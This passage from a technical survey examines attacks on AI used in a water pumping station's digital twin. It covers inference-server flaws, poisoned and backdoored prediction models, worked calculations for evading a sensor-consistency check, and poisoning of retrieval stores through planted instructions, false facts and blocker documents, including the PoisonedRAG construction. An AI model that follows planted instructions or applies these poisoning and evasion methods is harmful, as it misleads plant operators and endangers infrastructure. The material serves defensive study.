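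The overly detailed error message in the first step revealed the only secret that protected the memory region, yet busy teams tend to leave such flaws for later because they look trivial by themselves. The chain also requires different access from ShadowMQ. Blocking the ports between workers would not stop it, because the attacker uses the same interface as the twin. Any program with permission to request a wear estimate might be able to start the chain.

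### Caches, distributed models and exhausted memory

LMCache is an open-source cache that speeds up language-model servers such as vLLM. On 7 October 2026 the security company JFrog disclosed that anyone who could connect to LMCache's standalone cache server could run code there without logging in. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-105192 and gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10. Such scores reflect how easy an attack is and how much damage it does, not how likely it is. JFrog's score assumes that other machines can reach the server. By default they cannot, but LMCache's example for Kubernetes, a system for running programs on a cluster of machines, opened the server's port on every network connection.

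No corrected version existed on the day of disclosure, but version 0.5.6 was available by 16 October, according to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026). The old messages already used msgpack, the format that Modular had adopted as a fix, but LMCache passed the contents of one special type of msgpack entry straight to pickle, an unsafe format. The new version accepts only a fixed list of data types. Its example setup listens only on the local machine, and its containers no longer run with full administrator rights.

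The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user filed six more reports about LMCache, alleging among other things that strangers could read cached data belonging to different customers. The maintainers had not confirmed any of the reports when The Hacker News wrote about them. At the pumping station, cached prompts would be useful to an attacker because they contain passages from manuals and work orders.

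Dropping pickle does not protect llama.cpp, an engine written in C and C++ for running language models on ordinary computers. Programs in these languages can write outside their allocated memory unless the programmer adds a check. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes such an error in the optional component that spreads a model over several machines. The component skipped its check for one unusual kind of request, so an attacker could crash the server or possibly run code on it. The flaw, CVE-2026-137567, affects builds b11450 to b12657. The developers released the fix, build b12658, on 24 November 2026, two days before VulnCheck disclosed the flaw, and nobody had reported an attack by 27 November.

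Faisal calls it the third critical flaw in that component in about five weeks. *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes an older, very similar flaw. In both, a zero in the request made the software skip a check. The project's documentation already called the component "fragile and insecure" and told users to keep it off open networks. People who run llama.cpp on a single machine and have never started the component are unaffected. Other parts of the engine have also had problems. Underhill's *DEF CON 34* (2026) reports on ten vulnerabilities that researchers presented at the hacking conference of that name in August.

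Some flaws let an attacker stop a server without taking control of it. In vLLM, the code for one family of image-reading models, Nemotron-VL, changed a limit on image size for the whole program, which let a stranger use up all the server's memory by sending it images. The flaw, CVE-2026-116177, affects versions 0.10.2 to 0.24.x. Ferris reported the fix in 0.25.0 as new on 26 October 2026, but the fix must be older, because version 0.30.0 came out on 22 September. An assistant that handles only text, like the station's, would not normally load this code.

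In November, OffSeq's *InternLM LMDeploy 0.9.0 through 0.18.0* (2026) recorded a flaw with the same effect in LMDeploy. llama.cpp's main server also had such a flaw, in the code that forces answers to follow a set grammar. The developers fixed it in build b12604.

If the wear model's server runs out of memory, the pumps keep running and the operators can still see the vibration readings. But if the twin keeps displaying an estimate of 18 days for two weeks, with no sign that it is old, that could be worse than displaying no estimate.

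### Gateways and model registries

A gateway such as LiteLLM, a popular open-source one, is a tempting target because it can store an access key for every model provider a company uses, and every prompt and answer passes through it. Cohen and Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, report problems in LiteLLM that they found at Wiz with the help of an AI coding tool. The most serious in practice was a mistake in the login for connections to external tools. The software treated an invalid key as possibly meant for another service and opened a session anyway. An intruder could then use any tools the company had made available to everyone, which might include a database or a file system.

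Attackers have used this flaw, CVE-2026-59822. CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and Wiz saw attacks on its honeypots, decoy servers set up to attract intruders. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the attackers' activities included credential theft and cryptocurrency mining. These crimes are equally profitable on a shop's server or a water company's. On 6 December, OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10* (2026) listed a new critical flaw in LiteLLM that lets a stranger read files without logging in.

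Another flaw in LiteLLM lets an administrator of the gateway run code with full rights inside its container. Wiz treats it as a serious step towards taking over a company's cloud account, but LiteLLM's maintainers rate its severity at 2.1 out of 10 because the attacker must already be an administrator. Both positions make sense if the gateway's administrator key is secret. The maintainers' score is a poor guide if the gateway still uses the example key from the setup guide, because anyone who has read the guide then has administrator access.

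Attackers have also exploited MLflow, which many teams use to track experiments and as a model registry. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) describes CVE-2026-64849, a flaw that lets outsiders make the MLflow server send requests to internal addresses and extract sensitive information from them. A firewall that blocks outsiders may well allow these requests because they come from a server inside the network. At the pumping station, a stolen registry password could be more useful to an attacker than the registry's own data. If the password allowed changes, the attacker could replace the wear model with another file, and the inference server might load it without raising an error.

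### Malicious model files

Opening a model file can run an attacker's code on the machine. PyTorch, one of the main machine-learning libraries, normally saves models with pickle, so a file that seems to contain only a trained model may also contain instructions. The mechanism is the same as in ShadowMQ, but the attacker does not have to reach the station's network, because an engineer downloads the file and brings it inside the firewall.

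CERT/CC describes a related flaw in SGLang. A script for replaying crash records opens them with pickle, so a malicious record runs code on the computer of whoever is investigating the crash. CERT/CC considers the flaw high in impact but narrow in application, since the attacker must first trick someone into using a malicious record or gain access to the folder where records are saved.

Safer formats exist, such as Safetensors, which stores arrays of numbers with their names and sizes but no executable code. The program that reads the file can still have a memory error, and the format doesn't verify that the numbers are the right ones. It also doesn't help with Triton's Python backend, where the model can be a Python program. Loading a supplier's model there means running the supplier's code, so somebody has to read the code first or run it where it can do little damage.

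The station's engineers trained the wear model themselves, so its file is a smaller worry than the language model they downloaded. Publishers often provide a checksum, a short code computed from the file, which the engineers can use to confirm that they have the file the publisher released, but not that the publisher is honest.

### What internet scans can and cannot count

Several companies have searched the internet for AI servers that anyone can reach. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN's researchers found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an authentication gate at the HTTP level. An endpoint is an address that accepts requests, and one company may have many, so the total is not a count of companies or break-ins.

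The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) describes how Wiz tested one product for one weakness. In February 2026, Wiz used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find 3,074 LiteLLM gateways, and 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the example administrator key. The owners of 191 of these had set no key, so any key would have worked, and the other 103 had kept the example. A second search in August found more than 85,000 gateways, but Wiz believes that most were honeypots or test systems, so the nearly 28-fold increase is not a reliable measure of growth in exposure.

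On 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 scanned for Ollama, the program that Fasha and colleagues used in their water-network prototype, and found 7,675 servers open to the internet. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, an Italian news item, 4,209 of them (54.8%) had traces in their model names that Rapid7 interpreted as evidence of unauthorised activity. This evidence is indirect, because a decoy or somebody's experiment could also have an odd model name. Intruder, another security company, used a more direct test, sending the word "Hello" to open Ollama servers that listed a model. An answer proves that strangers can use the model, but not that any have done so with bad intent.

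These scans cover the public internet, and an industrial inference server may not be on it. The pumping station's servers sit behind firewalls and would not appear in any of the totals. The 9.6% figure for gateways that use the example key therefore can't be applied to waterworks. The share there could be lower if industrial engineers are more careful than the average owner of an exposed server, or higher because people who rely on a firewall have less reason to set a key. Ferris describes many companies running vLLM on an internal port under a "trust the LAN" assumption, which fails once an intruder gets into the local network.

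Attackers can sometimes reach an internal server without breaking into the network first. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) describes a flaw in Ray, a framework for spreading machine-learning work over many machines. The flaw let a malicious website or advertisement send commands to Ray through a visitor's browser. The browser runs inside the firewall, so it can reach services that the website's owner cannot. CISA reported in August that attackers were exploiting the flaw and gave US federal agencies three days to install the fix, version 2.52.0. An engineer at the station could expose the inference server in a similar way by browsing the web on a laptop that has access to it.

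The scans are therefore better evidence of how people set up AI servers than of how exposed industrial systems are. Many people install AI servers without a login, and some of them presumably install servers in factories using the same setup guides.

### How much the fixes help

Replacing pickle with a plain data format is the most thorough fix for unsafe deserialisation, because attackers can no longer send instructions. The replacement has to be complete, as the exception in LMCache showed, and it does not fix memory errors or missing logins.

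NVIDIA chose message authentication for TensorRT-LLM. In the standard method, called HMAC, both workers hold a secret key *k*. The sender uses it to compute a short tag *t* from the message *m* and sends the two together:

t = HMAC(k, m)

The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the message if the two tags differ. An attacker without the key cannot produce a valid tag, even after seeing many genuine messages. The receiver must compare the tags before it opens the message, or it repeats LMDeploy's mistake. Authentication also does not protect against anyone who has the key, so if the messages are still pickles, an attacker who takes over one worker can use its key to take over the others.

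Restricting where a server listens is simpler. A server that accepts connections only from its own machine cannot be reached directly from the office network or the internet, although the Ray case shows that an attacker can bypass this restriction through a browser on the same machine. The restriction is impossible when a model runs on several machines. A firewall can then limit which machines may connect, but The Hacker News points out that with LMCache any machine on the permitted list could still run code on the server.

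A patch removes a particular flaw if the owner installs it. llama.cpp users had a fix two days before the flaw became public, while LMCache users had to wait up to nine days after disclosure. A waterworks that can interrupt its systems only at planned shutdowns may take much longer to install a patch.

Disabling unneeded components and features deserves more attention than it gets. The llama.cpp flaw requires the component for running across several machines, the LMCache flaw requires a standalone cache server, and the SGLang flaws require particular features. A wear model for a few pumps is small enough to run in one process on one computer, with no cache or gateway. This setup would avoid many of the flaws described here, even before they were discovered. The station would still depend on NVIDIA's patch for the Triton chain, which uses the interface that the twin cannot do without.

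### What an attacker gains at the pumping station

An attacker who can run code on the wear model's server can copy the model, see every reading the twin sends to it, and return any estimate they like. Operators could then see a healthy bearing when the model had predicted a failing one. Retraining the model would not fix this, because the false estimate does not come from the model.

The vibration reading reaches the SCADA screen by another route, so an operator who sees the 4.6 millimetres per second can still become suspicious. The attacker cannot rewrite the historian unless the server stores a password with write access. The inference server has no function for changing a setpoint, and the safety instrumented system uses its own pressure sensor.

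However, the attacker controls a computer as well as a model. The wear model's server is on level 3, one level above the SCADA system, and firewalls usually permit some connections between neighbouring levels. Whether the attacker can get any further depends on the firewall rules and on the logins protecting the systems behind them.

The language model's server is further from the pumps, but an attacker who controls it, unlike one who controls the wear model's server, can read the operators' questions and the retrieved documents and write the assistant's answers. Since the surrounding software turns the model's output into function calls, the attacker can also make the agent propose a setpoint of 3.8 bar, with a plausible explanation. The attacker doesn't need to trick the language model with a planted document, so a filter that searches documents for hidden instructions would find nothing.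 An operator must still approve the proposal.

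## Manipulated, poisoned and stolen prediction models

A digital twin can mislead its operators even when its inference server works as designed. If someone changes the vibration reading from pump 2 from 4.6 to 3.1 millimetres per second before it reaches the historian, the wear model receives the false value. The model correctly computes that a bearing with this reading is healthy, so no amber warning appears on the screen.

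### What each attack requires

False sensor data means any readings that an attacker has changed. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) simulates several forms, including a constant error, a slow ramp and a replay of old readings. An adversarial input is false sensor data that the attacker has calculated from the model's behaviour, so that a small change to the readings causes a large change in the output.

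In training-data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters records before engineers use them to train the model. In a backdoor attack, the model learns from the poisoned records to give a false output whenever its input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model otherwise works normally, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor.

Attackers may also want to steal information. In model extraction, they train a copy of the model on its answers to many queries. They can also use the answers to infer which records, or what kind of records, the engineers used for training.

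| Attack | What the attacker must be able to do | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor data | Alter readings on their way to the twin | Which values look normal |
| Adversarial input | Alter a few chosen readings | How the model responds, from its file or from many queries |
| Training-data poisoning | Add or alter records before training | Roughly how engineers collect and use the data |
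| Backdoor | Alter training records, and later produce the trigger | The training data, but not necessarily the model |
| Model extraction | Send many queries and record the answers | The format and normal range of the inputs |
| Inference about training data | Send queries and record the answers | Often a candidate record to test |

An attacker who can replace the model file needs none of these methods.

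### The smallest change that works

Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, write the adversarial-input problem as a search for the smallest change that alters a classifier's decision and stays within given limits. If a positive score *s* means "warn the operator", an attacker who wants to suppress the warning has to solve:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to s(x + δ) < 0 and g(x + δ) ≤ c

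Here x is the list of true readings and δ the list of changes. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The condition on g represents physical limits, such as a maximum flow or a fixed relation between two sensors.

Suppose the pumping station used a simple linear wear score with three sensors. Each reading is expressed in standard deviations from its usual value, and the weights are invented:

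s(x) = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ − 3

The sensors measure vibration (x₁), motor current (x₂) and flow (x₃). Tonight the vibration is 3 and the other two readings are 0, so the score is 3 and the operator gets a warning. The attacker could suppress it by lowering the vibration reading by 1.5, but it is more efficient to change all three readings in proportion to their weights, w = (2, 2, −1):

δ = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖² = −(3/9) · (2, 2, −1) = (−0.67, −0.67, +0.33)

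This change has size 1 and brings the score down to exactly zero. Any further change in the same direction removes the warning.

At a constant outlet pressure, a pump needs more power to move more water, so current and flow should rise and fall together. The engineers therefore add a check that raises an alarm if x₂ and x₃ differ by more than 0.5. The attacker's first solution lowers the current and raises the flow, leaving a gap of 1, which triggers the alarm. The best solution that passes the check lowers the vibration by 1 and the current by 0.5, and leaves the flow unchanged.

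| Limits on the attacker | Vibration | Current | Flow | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.67 | −0.67 | +0.33 | 1.00 |
| Current and flow within 0.5 of each other | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0 | 1.12 |
| Current and flow exactly equal | −1.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 1.41 |
| Within 0.5, and vibration sensor out of reach | 0 | −2.50 | −2.00 | 3.20 |

The check rules out the first solution but makes the attack only 12% larger. A stricter check would help more, but ordinary sensor noise would keep setting it off. Securing the vibration sensor helps most, because the attacker then has to report a current and a flow so far below normal that an operator would probably notice.

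### Experiments on detectors and twins

Much of the early evidence comes from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for security research. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes how Zizzo and colleagues hid real attacks on the plant from a detector by altering an average of 2.87 of the 12 monitored sensors. It also describes a study on water-distribution data in which Erba and colleagues found that replaying old readings worked poorly unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the measurements.

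Nishad and colleagues tested their method on neural networks trained with data from SWaT and from WADI, a water-distribution testbed. Their attacker knew everything about the classifier and the physical checks, which were linear relations learned from normal readings. The attack succeeded in 91.2% of cases on SWaT and 25.6% on WADI, compared with 32.8% and 1.0% for a standard attack that ignored the relations. Checks like these are therefore much better at stopping attacks that ignore the relations than attacks that account for them.

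A second version of the attack adds the same change to every reading, so the attacker does not need to know the readings in advance. It succeeded in 49.6% of cases on SWaT and 12.2% on WADI. These tests started from normal readings, so success meant causing a false alarm. That is less serious than concealing a fault, at least until operators start ignoring the alarms.

Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment on a twin, described in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*. They trained four kinds of neural network to replace a slow simulation of a type of heat exchanger considered for advanced reactors. Each network takes 102 inputs (the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat at 100 points along the wall) and predicts pressure and velocity throughout the exchanger. All four had errors of about 1.5% or less on normal test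 data. The attacker could query the network but not inspect it, and had to keep each altered input within one standard deviation of its average.

Roy and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed the prediction by more than 30%. Attacks that altered three inputs succeeded in 94.5% of 310 test cases on the weakest network and in 13% to 25% on the others. Random changes of the same kind succeeded in 1.0% of cases on the weakest network.

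Attacks on a single input succeeded in only 9% to 25% of cases, but all the successful ones passed a standard check for unusual outputs. When the attacker changed three or more inputs, the attack nearly always worked, but at most 28% of the successful attacks passed the check.

The 30% measure compares the prediction for the altered inputs with the prediction for the original ones. A correct simulation would also predict a different flow if the fluid came in faster, so some of the "error" may be the correct prediction for the altered inputs. Either way, the prediction would mislead an operator, but a better network would not fix that part of the error.

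To explain why the networks differ, Roy and colleagues measure how strongly the output responds to each input, sᵢ, and compute an effective number of sensitive inputs:

d = (Σsᵢ)² / Σsᵢ²

For the linear wear score, with sensitivities of 2, 2 and 1, this gives 25/9, or about 2.8 out of 3. The weakest network had a value of only 4.4 out of 102, so an attacker who found the right few inputs could do great damage. Two of the others had values of about 32. The fourth had an even lower value, 1.0, but it can only output combinations of 32 smooth patterns, which limits how wrong it can be.

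### Copying a model through its answers

Roy and colleagues' attack works without the model file but needs many queries. For three inputs, the search tries 120 candidate changes in each of up to 150 rounds, which is up to 18,000 queries per attack. This takes two minutes on an unrestricted graphics processor, but would take two months if the inference server answered only one query every five minutes.

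An attacker who can collect enough answers over time can get around such a query limit by using model extraction to make a copy of the model. The attacker can then search for adversarial inputs on the copy, without a limit on queries. The copy may need to resemble the original closely. When Roy and colleagues tested single-input attacks that had succeeded against one network on networks of a different design, between 2% and 36% still worked.

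Fernandez and colleagues describe two attacks that reveal information about a model's training data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. The attacker can train several stand-in models on known data to learn how a model's outputs differ between records that were in its training data and records that weren't. A simpler method is to check whether the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. In model inversion, the attacker infers sensitive features of the training data from the model's outputs.

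The survey does not test these attacks on a twin, so it's hard to say how well they would work on a wear model. The station's vibration readings are hardly secret. A supplier that trains one model on readings from many factories has more to lose, because the readings could reveal when and how hard a customer's production line was running.

### Poisoned training data

Anomaly detectors often learn from normal data only, so they treat anything in the training set as normal. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when attack records get into that set. This could happen through a compromised historian or because somebody accidentally exports the wrong week. They trained 11 detectors on SWaT data and added attack records equal to 1% to 10% of the number of normal records. They assumed an attacker who knew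 the general method and the data format but not the details of each model.

The best detector on clean data, a neural network that processes sequences of readings, had an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 means catching every attack without false alarms. Its score fell to 0.44 when the attacker added 1% of randomly chosen attack records to the training data. Three methods that compare each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data fell even further. A few planted records are enough to give a later attack close neighbours, which makes it look familiar.

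Principal component analysis (PCA), which describes normal operation with a few broad patterns, lost at most 0.045 from its score. Its score on clean data was lower, at 0.81. An engineer who chose a detector only by its score on clean data would therefore pick one of the most fragile.

The losses may be exaggerated because Ozbek and colleagues split most of the data at random, so records from neighbouring moments of the same attack could end up in both the training and test sets. A real attacker would have to predict what a future attack will look like. Small random errors in the normal records, which did not require this prediction, did little harm.

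In *BALLAST* (2026), an attacker poisoned 10% of the data of a twin that approves control actions. The twin then approved an action that led outside the safe operating region in 78.5% of 100 trials.

### Backdoors in forecasts

A backdoored wear model might forecast low vibration whenever the flow readings follow a slightly unusual pattern for an hour, regardless of the bearing's condition. The attacker needs access twice, first to poison the training data and later to produce the pattern. An attacker who can still alter the vibration readings at that stage has little need for a backdoor. It is more useful to someone who can reach only the flow sensor or can produce the pattern by opening a tap.

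*Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) assumes that the attacker has all the training data but does not know what kind of model the engineers will train. Early attacks on forecasts could change the next 12 time steps, and *BadTime* (2025) extended this to 720. *Mind the Intention* (2026) aims backdoors at forecasts used to run electricity distribution networks.

Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, found a weakness in these attacks. A model trained to minimise the squared error learns the average of what followed each kind of history in the training data. Therefore:

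forecast with trigger − natural forecast = average false change planted after the trigger

An attacker can disguise the trigger and vary the false data from place to place. But if the false changes average out to zero, the model learns no backdoor, so a consistent difference must remain in the training data.

Their defence, SafeTime, searches for such differences before training. It compares each suspicious stretch of data with the same time of day on other days, so that ordinary daily patterns don't look like attacks. It then replaces the suspicious values with estimates from other sensors. Obioma and colleagues tested it on traffic, weather and electricity data, and measured how much more often the attack succeeded with the trigger than without it. This difference was as high as 0.998 before the defence and at most 0.096 afterwards.

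### Why retraining keeps the risk open

Engineers retrain a twin's models because equipment ages and operating conditions change. Each retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the data. Suppose the station retrains its wear model every month on the latest month's readings, and warns the operators if the residual exceeds 1. The model predicts a vibration of 3.1 for a healthy bearing. An attacker raises the reported vibration by 0.3 each month, too little to trigger a warning. After five months the model predicts 4.6, so a bearing that really vibrates at 4.6 has a residual of zero.

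The usual defences are poorly suited to this. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) points out that most assume only a small fraction of the training data is poisoned. In the example, however, every vibration reading in the latest batch is false. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proposes a check between successive updates, but its guarantee requires the number of poisoned updates to grow more slowly than the total number, so it does not cover an attacker who poisons every update.

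The station could keep the original model and compare each new one with it. This would reveal a rise from 3.1 to 4.6 since the pump was installed, even if each monthly jump of 0.3 looked harmless. It would also catch a problem that can occur without an attacker, when a model retrained on data from a slowly failing bearing learns to treat failure as normal.

### Telling an attack from wear

This kind of comparison shows that something has changed, but not why. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated four oil wells with 15 instruments and trained a classifier to attribute deviations to a fault, the weather or an attack. It detected the simulated attacks after a median of 1.7 hours. It correctly identified 42% of them as attacks when the alarm was raised, and 73% six hours later. The researchers had deliberately made some single-sensor faults and attacks almost identical, as real ones may well be.

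If all the sensors on one gateway go wrong at once, an attack on the gateway is more likely than simultaneous wear. Exactly repeated noise suggests a replay, because real noise does not repeat. Errors that rise and fall with the temperature suggest that the weather is the cause. However, waiting for such evidence can give an attack more time to do damage. In Aljumaily and colleagues' cost model, it is better to decide at once if an attack in progress does more damage per hour than roughly 0.4% to 0.8% of the total cost of missing it.

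*BALLAST* treats a mismatch as an attack only if it crosses the threshold within an hour, since wear usually takes weeks. An attacker who knows this rule can evade it by introducing the mismatch slowly. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, tested their detector on false readings that grew over 30 days. The detector took a median of 79 hours to flag them and failed to flag 26% within a week, compared with 15 hours and 3% for replays.

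Detectors that collect evidence over time work better than those that judge each moment separately. In *Detect First, Explain Later*, Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026) wrote rules such as "an open valve means more flow" and tested them on industrial data. Their detector failed completely without a memory of earlier violations. With that memory, it raised 4 false alarms on the main dataset, compared with 328 for a standard machine-learning detector.

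Genuine changes can also look like attacks. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues ran their detector on pedestrian counts from Melbourne during the pandemic, when the streets emptied. Although its alarm threshold adjusts to new conditions, the detector flagged 42% of the hours in the first month as suspicious and took 19 days to settle. The threshold has to adjust, but if it adapts to a real change in three weeks, it might also adapt to a patient attacker's false one. At the pumping station, a technician with a hand-held vibration meter could check in a few minutes whether a change was real.

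### Defences against an attacker who knows them

The *BALLAST* experiment used an independent check that each tank's change in level matched the water flowing in and out. This check cut the attacker's success rate from 78.5% to 12.1%, but the experiment did not include attackers who know the equation behind it and falsify several readings consistently. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated such an attacker, who altered seven sensors while keeping nearly all the physical relations intact. Their system detected 45% of these attacks but identified only 2% as attacks.

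Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues give the clearest measurement of how much a physics check limits an attack. Their twin estimates how many people are walking along every street in central Melbourne from just 58 counters. Its physics check tests whether people who enter a junction leave it again, allowing for places such as shops and stations. The attacker knows the whole model and the alarm threshold. With one compromised counter, the attacker could misplace 9.4% of the pedestrian traffic without the check and 4.3% with it. With 20 compromised counters, about a third of the total, the attacker could misplace 62.8% without the check, and the check reduced this by only 12 percentage points. These are the strongest attacks their search found, so stronger ones may exist.

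Even in a waterworks, which follows more reliable laws than a crowd does, those laws do not stop an informed attacker. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues cite work by Albustami and Taha on water networks, in which attacks that obeyed the hydraulic laws lasted a long time and required only local knowledge of the targeted sensors.

Redundant sensors can make an attack harder. If the station had three vibration sensors on each pump and used the middle value, the attacker would have to falsify two of them. The benefit disappears if all three send their readings through one gateway, because an attacker who breaks into it can falsify them all. Independent wiring may therefore improve security more than a fourth sensor would.

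Robust training, which limits how much bad data can affect a model, has mixed results against informed attackers. Ozbek and colleagues found that PCA held up well in their tests, but the planted records were not designed to defeat it. They cite earlier work by Rubinstein and colleagues showing that poisoning can distort PCA detectors.

SafeTime did much better. Obioma and colleagues let an attacker run the complete defence on each candidate set of poisoned data before choosing one. The resulting backdoors had effects of 0.73 to 0.95 without the defence and 0.003 to 0.015 with it. But SafeTime assumes that most sensors are uncompromised and that their readings can be used to reconstruct the poisoned ones. Reconstruction worked for traffic sensors on connected roads, but less well for 4 of the 21 weather measurements, which the others could not predict accurately. The vibration of a single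 bearing may be just as hard to reconstruct from the station's other sensors.

Roy and colleagues suggest running several different networks and comparing their answers, because few attacks on one network worked on another. They have not tested this defence. They designed each attack to fool one network, but an attacker who knew about the comparison would search for inputs that fool all the networks at once.

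## Planted documents in retrieval data stores

A contractor's false work order can mislead the pumping station's assistant even if every sensor, server and model is sound. Retraining the language model would not remove the work order, because it is in the data store.

### From document to answer

Industrial RAG systems can add a keyword index and a second round of ranking to embedding search. *RAG-Based Auto-Configuration for Industrial Fieldbus Devices* (Ganie, Ezzini and Marazi, 2026) gives the settings of one such system, CLARITY, which searches industrial device manuals and writes configurations for the devices.

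1. CLARITY ingests a PDF manual and splits it into passages of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each passage overlaps the next by 64 tokens to avoid cutting table rows in half.
2. It indexes each passage twice, by an embedding of 1,024 numbers and by keywords. Embeddings are good at matching paraphrases but can miss exact identifiers such as part numbers.
3. For each question, it takes the best 20 passages from each index.
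4. A second model, the reranker, compares the question with each candidate passage and ranks them again.
5. The top five passages go into the prompt, from which the language model writes the answer.

A prompt has limited space, so a planted passage can push out a genuine one as well as contradict it. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, consider prompt construction a neglected weakness.

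The search usually ranks passages by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings. For a question *q* and a passage *d*:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in the same position in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two embeddings together. Embeddings that point the same way score 1, and embeddings at right angles score 0.

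Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and an operator asks for the vibration limit of pump 2's bearings. Her question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). The genuine passage in the manual has (0.8, 0.6), and a planted work order has (0.5, 0.866). All three have length 1, so the division changes nothing:

genuine passage: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96

planted passage: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.866 ≈ 0.99

The planted passage outranks the manual's because the retrieval score measures relevance, not accuracy. An attacker who can guess the question can tailor a passage to it, which gives them an advantage over the manual's author, who wrote for a general audience without knowing the question. The reranker also scores relevance, so it offers little protection against a false passage that is on topic.

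### False facts, instructions and blockers

A planted document can contain false information, such as a bearing limit of 7.5 millimetres per second when the manual gives 5.5. The model may then use the false figure because it is designed to use the retrieved passages.

Instead of a false fact, the document can contain an instruction to the model, such as to tell anyone who asks that pump 2 is healthy. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker's text reaches the model through a retrieved document rather than the user's message. The attacker can also use it to instruct an agent to use its tools, whereas a false fact can lead to tool use only if it convinces the agent to act.

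The third kind of document is meant to block an answer. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) showed that a single "blocker" document can make a RAG system refuse to answer a chosen question. Some attacks try to block every question that contains a certain phrase, such as "pump 2". An operator who sees a refusal can fetch the paper manual, but a confident false answer gives her no reason to.

Planted instructions, false facts and blocking attacks all work in laboratory tests. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks on a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and a store of Wikipedia passages. Planted instructions produced the attacker's answer to 94% of the target questions, and false facts did so for 51% to 89%, depending on the method. The best blocking attack aimed at particular questions stopped 87% of the answers.

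### PoisonedRAG

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) described the best-known attack with false facts in *PoisonedRAG*. They derived two conditions for a planted text to work: the search must return the text for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's answer when the text is in its prompt (the generation condition).

The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question is easy to retrieve but contains no false answer, while a persuasive false passage may not resemble the question closely enough. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text *P* from two parts, joined end to end:

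P = S + I

The first part, *S*, is the target question itself, because no other text matches the question more closely. The second part, *I*, is a passage of about 30 words that presents the false answer as fact. GPT-4 wrote this passage, and the researchers had it rewritten until a model given only the passage produced the false answer, which took about two attempts on average. The attacker needs permission to add text but no access to the search software, the existing documents or the model.

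In the main experiment, Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each of 100 questions in a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The system retrieved five passages per question and used Google's PaLM 2 to answer. It retrieved 96% of the planted texts for their target questions and gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions.

Two simpler attacks confirmed that both conditions matter. When the researchers planted only copies of the question, the search returned all of them, but the attack succeeded just 3% of the time. When they planted only the false passages, the search returned 48% of them and the attack succeeded 69% of the time.

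The 97% figure needs careful interpretation. With five planted texts and room for only five passages in the prompt, the model rarely saw a genuine passage, so it had little to check the false claim against. Success fell when the system retrieved more than five passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved passages include more planted texts than correct ones. The models tested are also old by now.

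### Replications and newer attacks

When Zhang and colleagues reran the PoisonedRAG attack on GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded on 62% of questions. Adding more passages with correct answers to the data store weakened every attack that had worked before.

| Attack, on GPT-4o-mini | Original store | More correct passages | Many more correct passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, a false fact presented as an update | 88% | 50% | 20% |
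| Planted instruction, tuned to the search software | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| Blocker document | 87% | 5% | 4% |

In the original store, the search found only one correct passage for most questions. A maintenance store may well be similar, because a manual is unlikely to repeat a bearing's limit several times. The search may also miss the passage that gives the limit, leaving no correct passage in the results to contradict a planted one. When Ganie and colleagues tried CLARITY on a real 254-page robot manual, the right passage was among the top ten results for only 40% of a small set of test questions.

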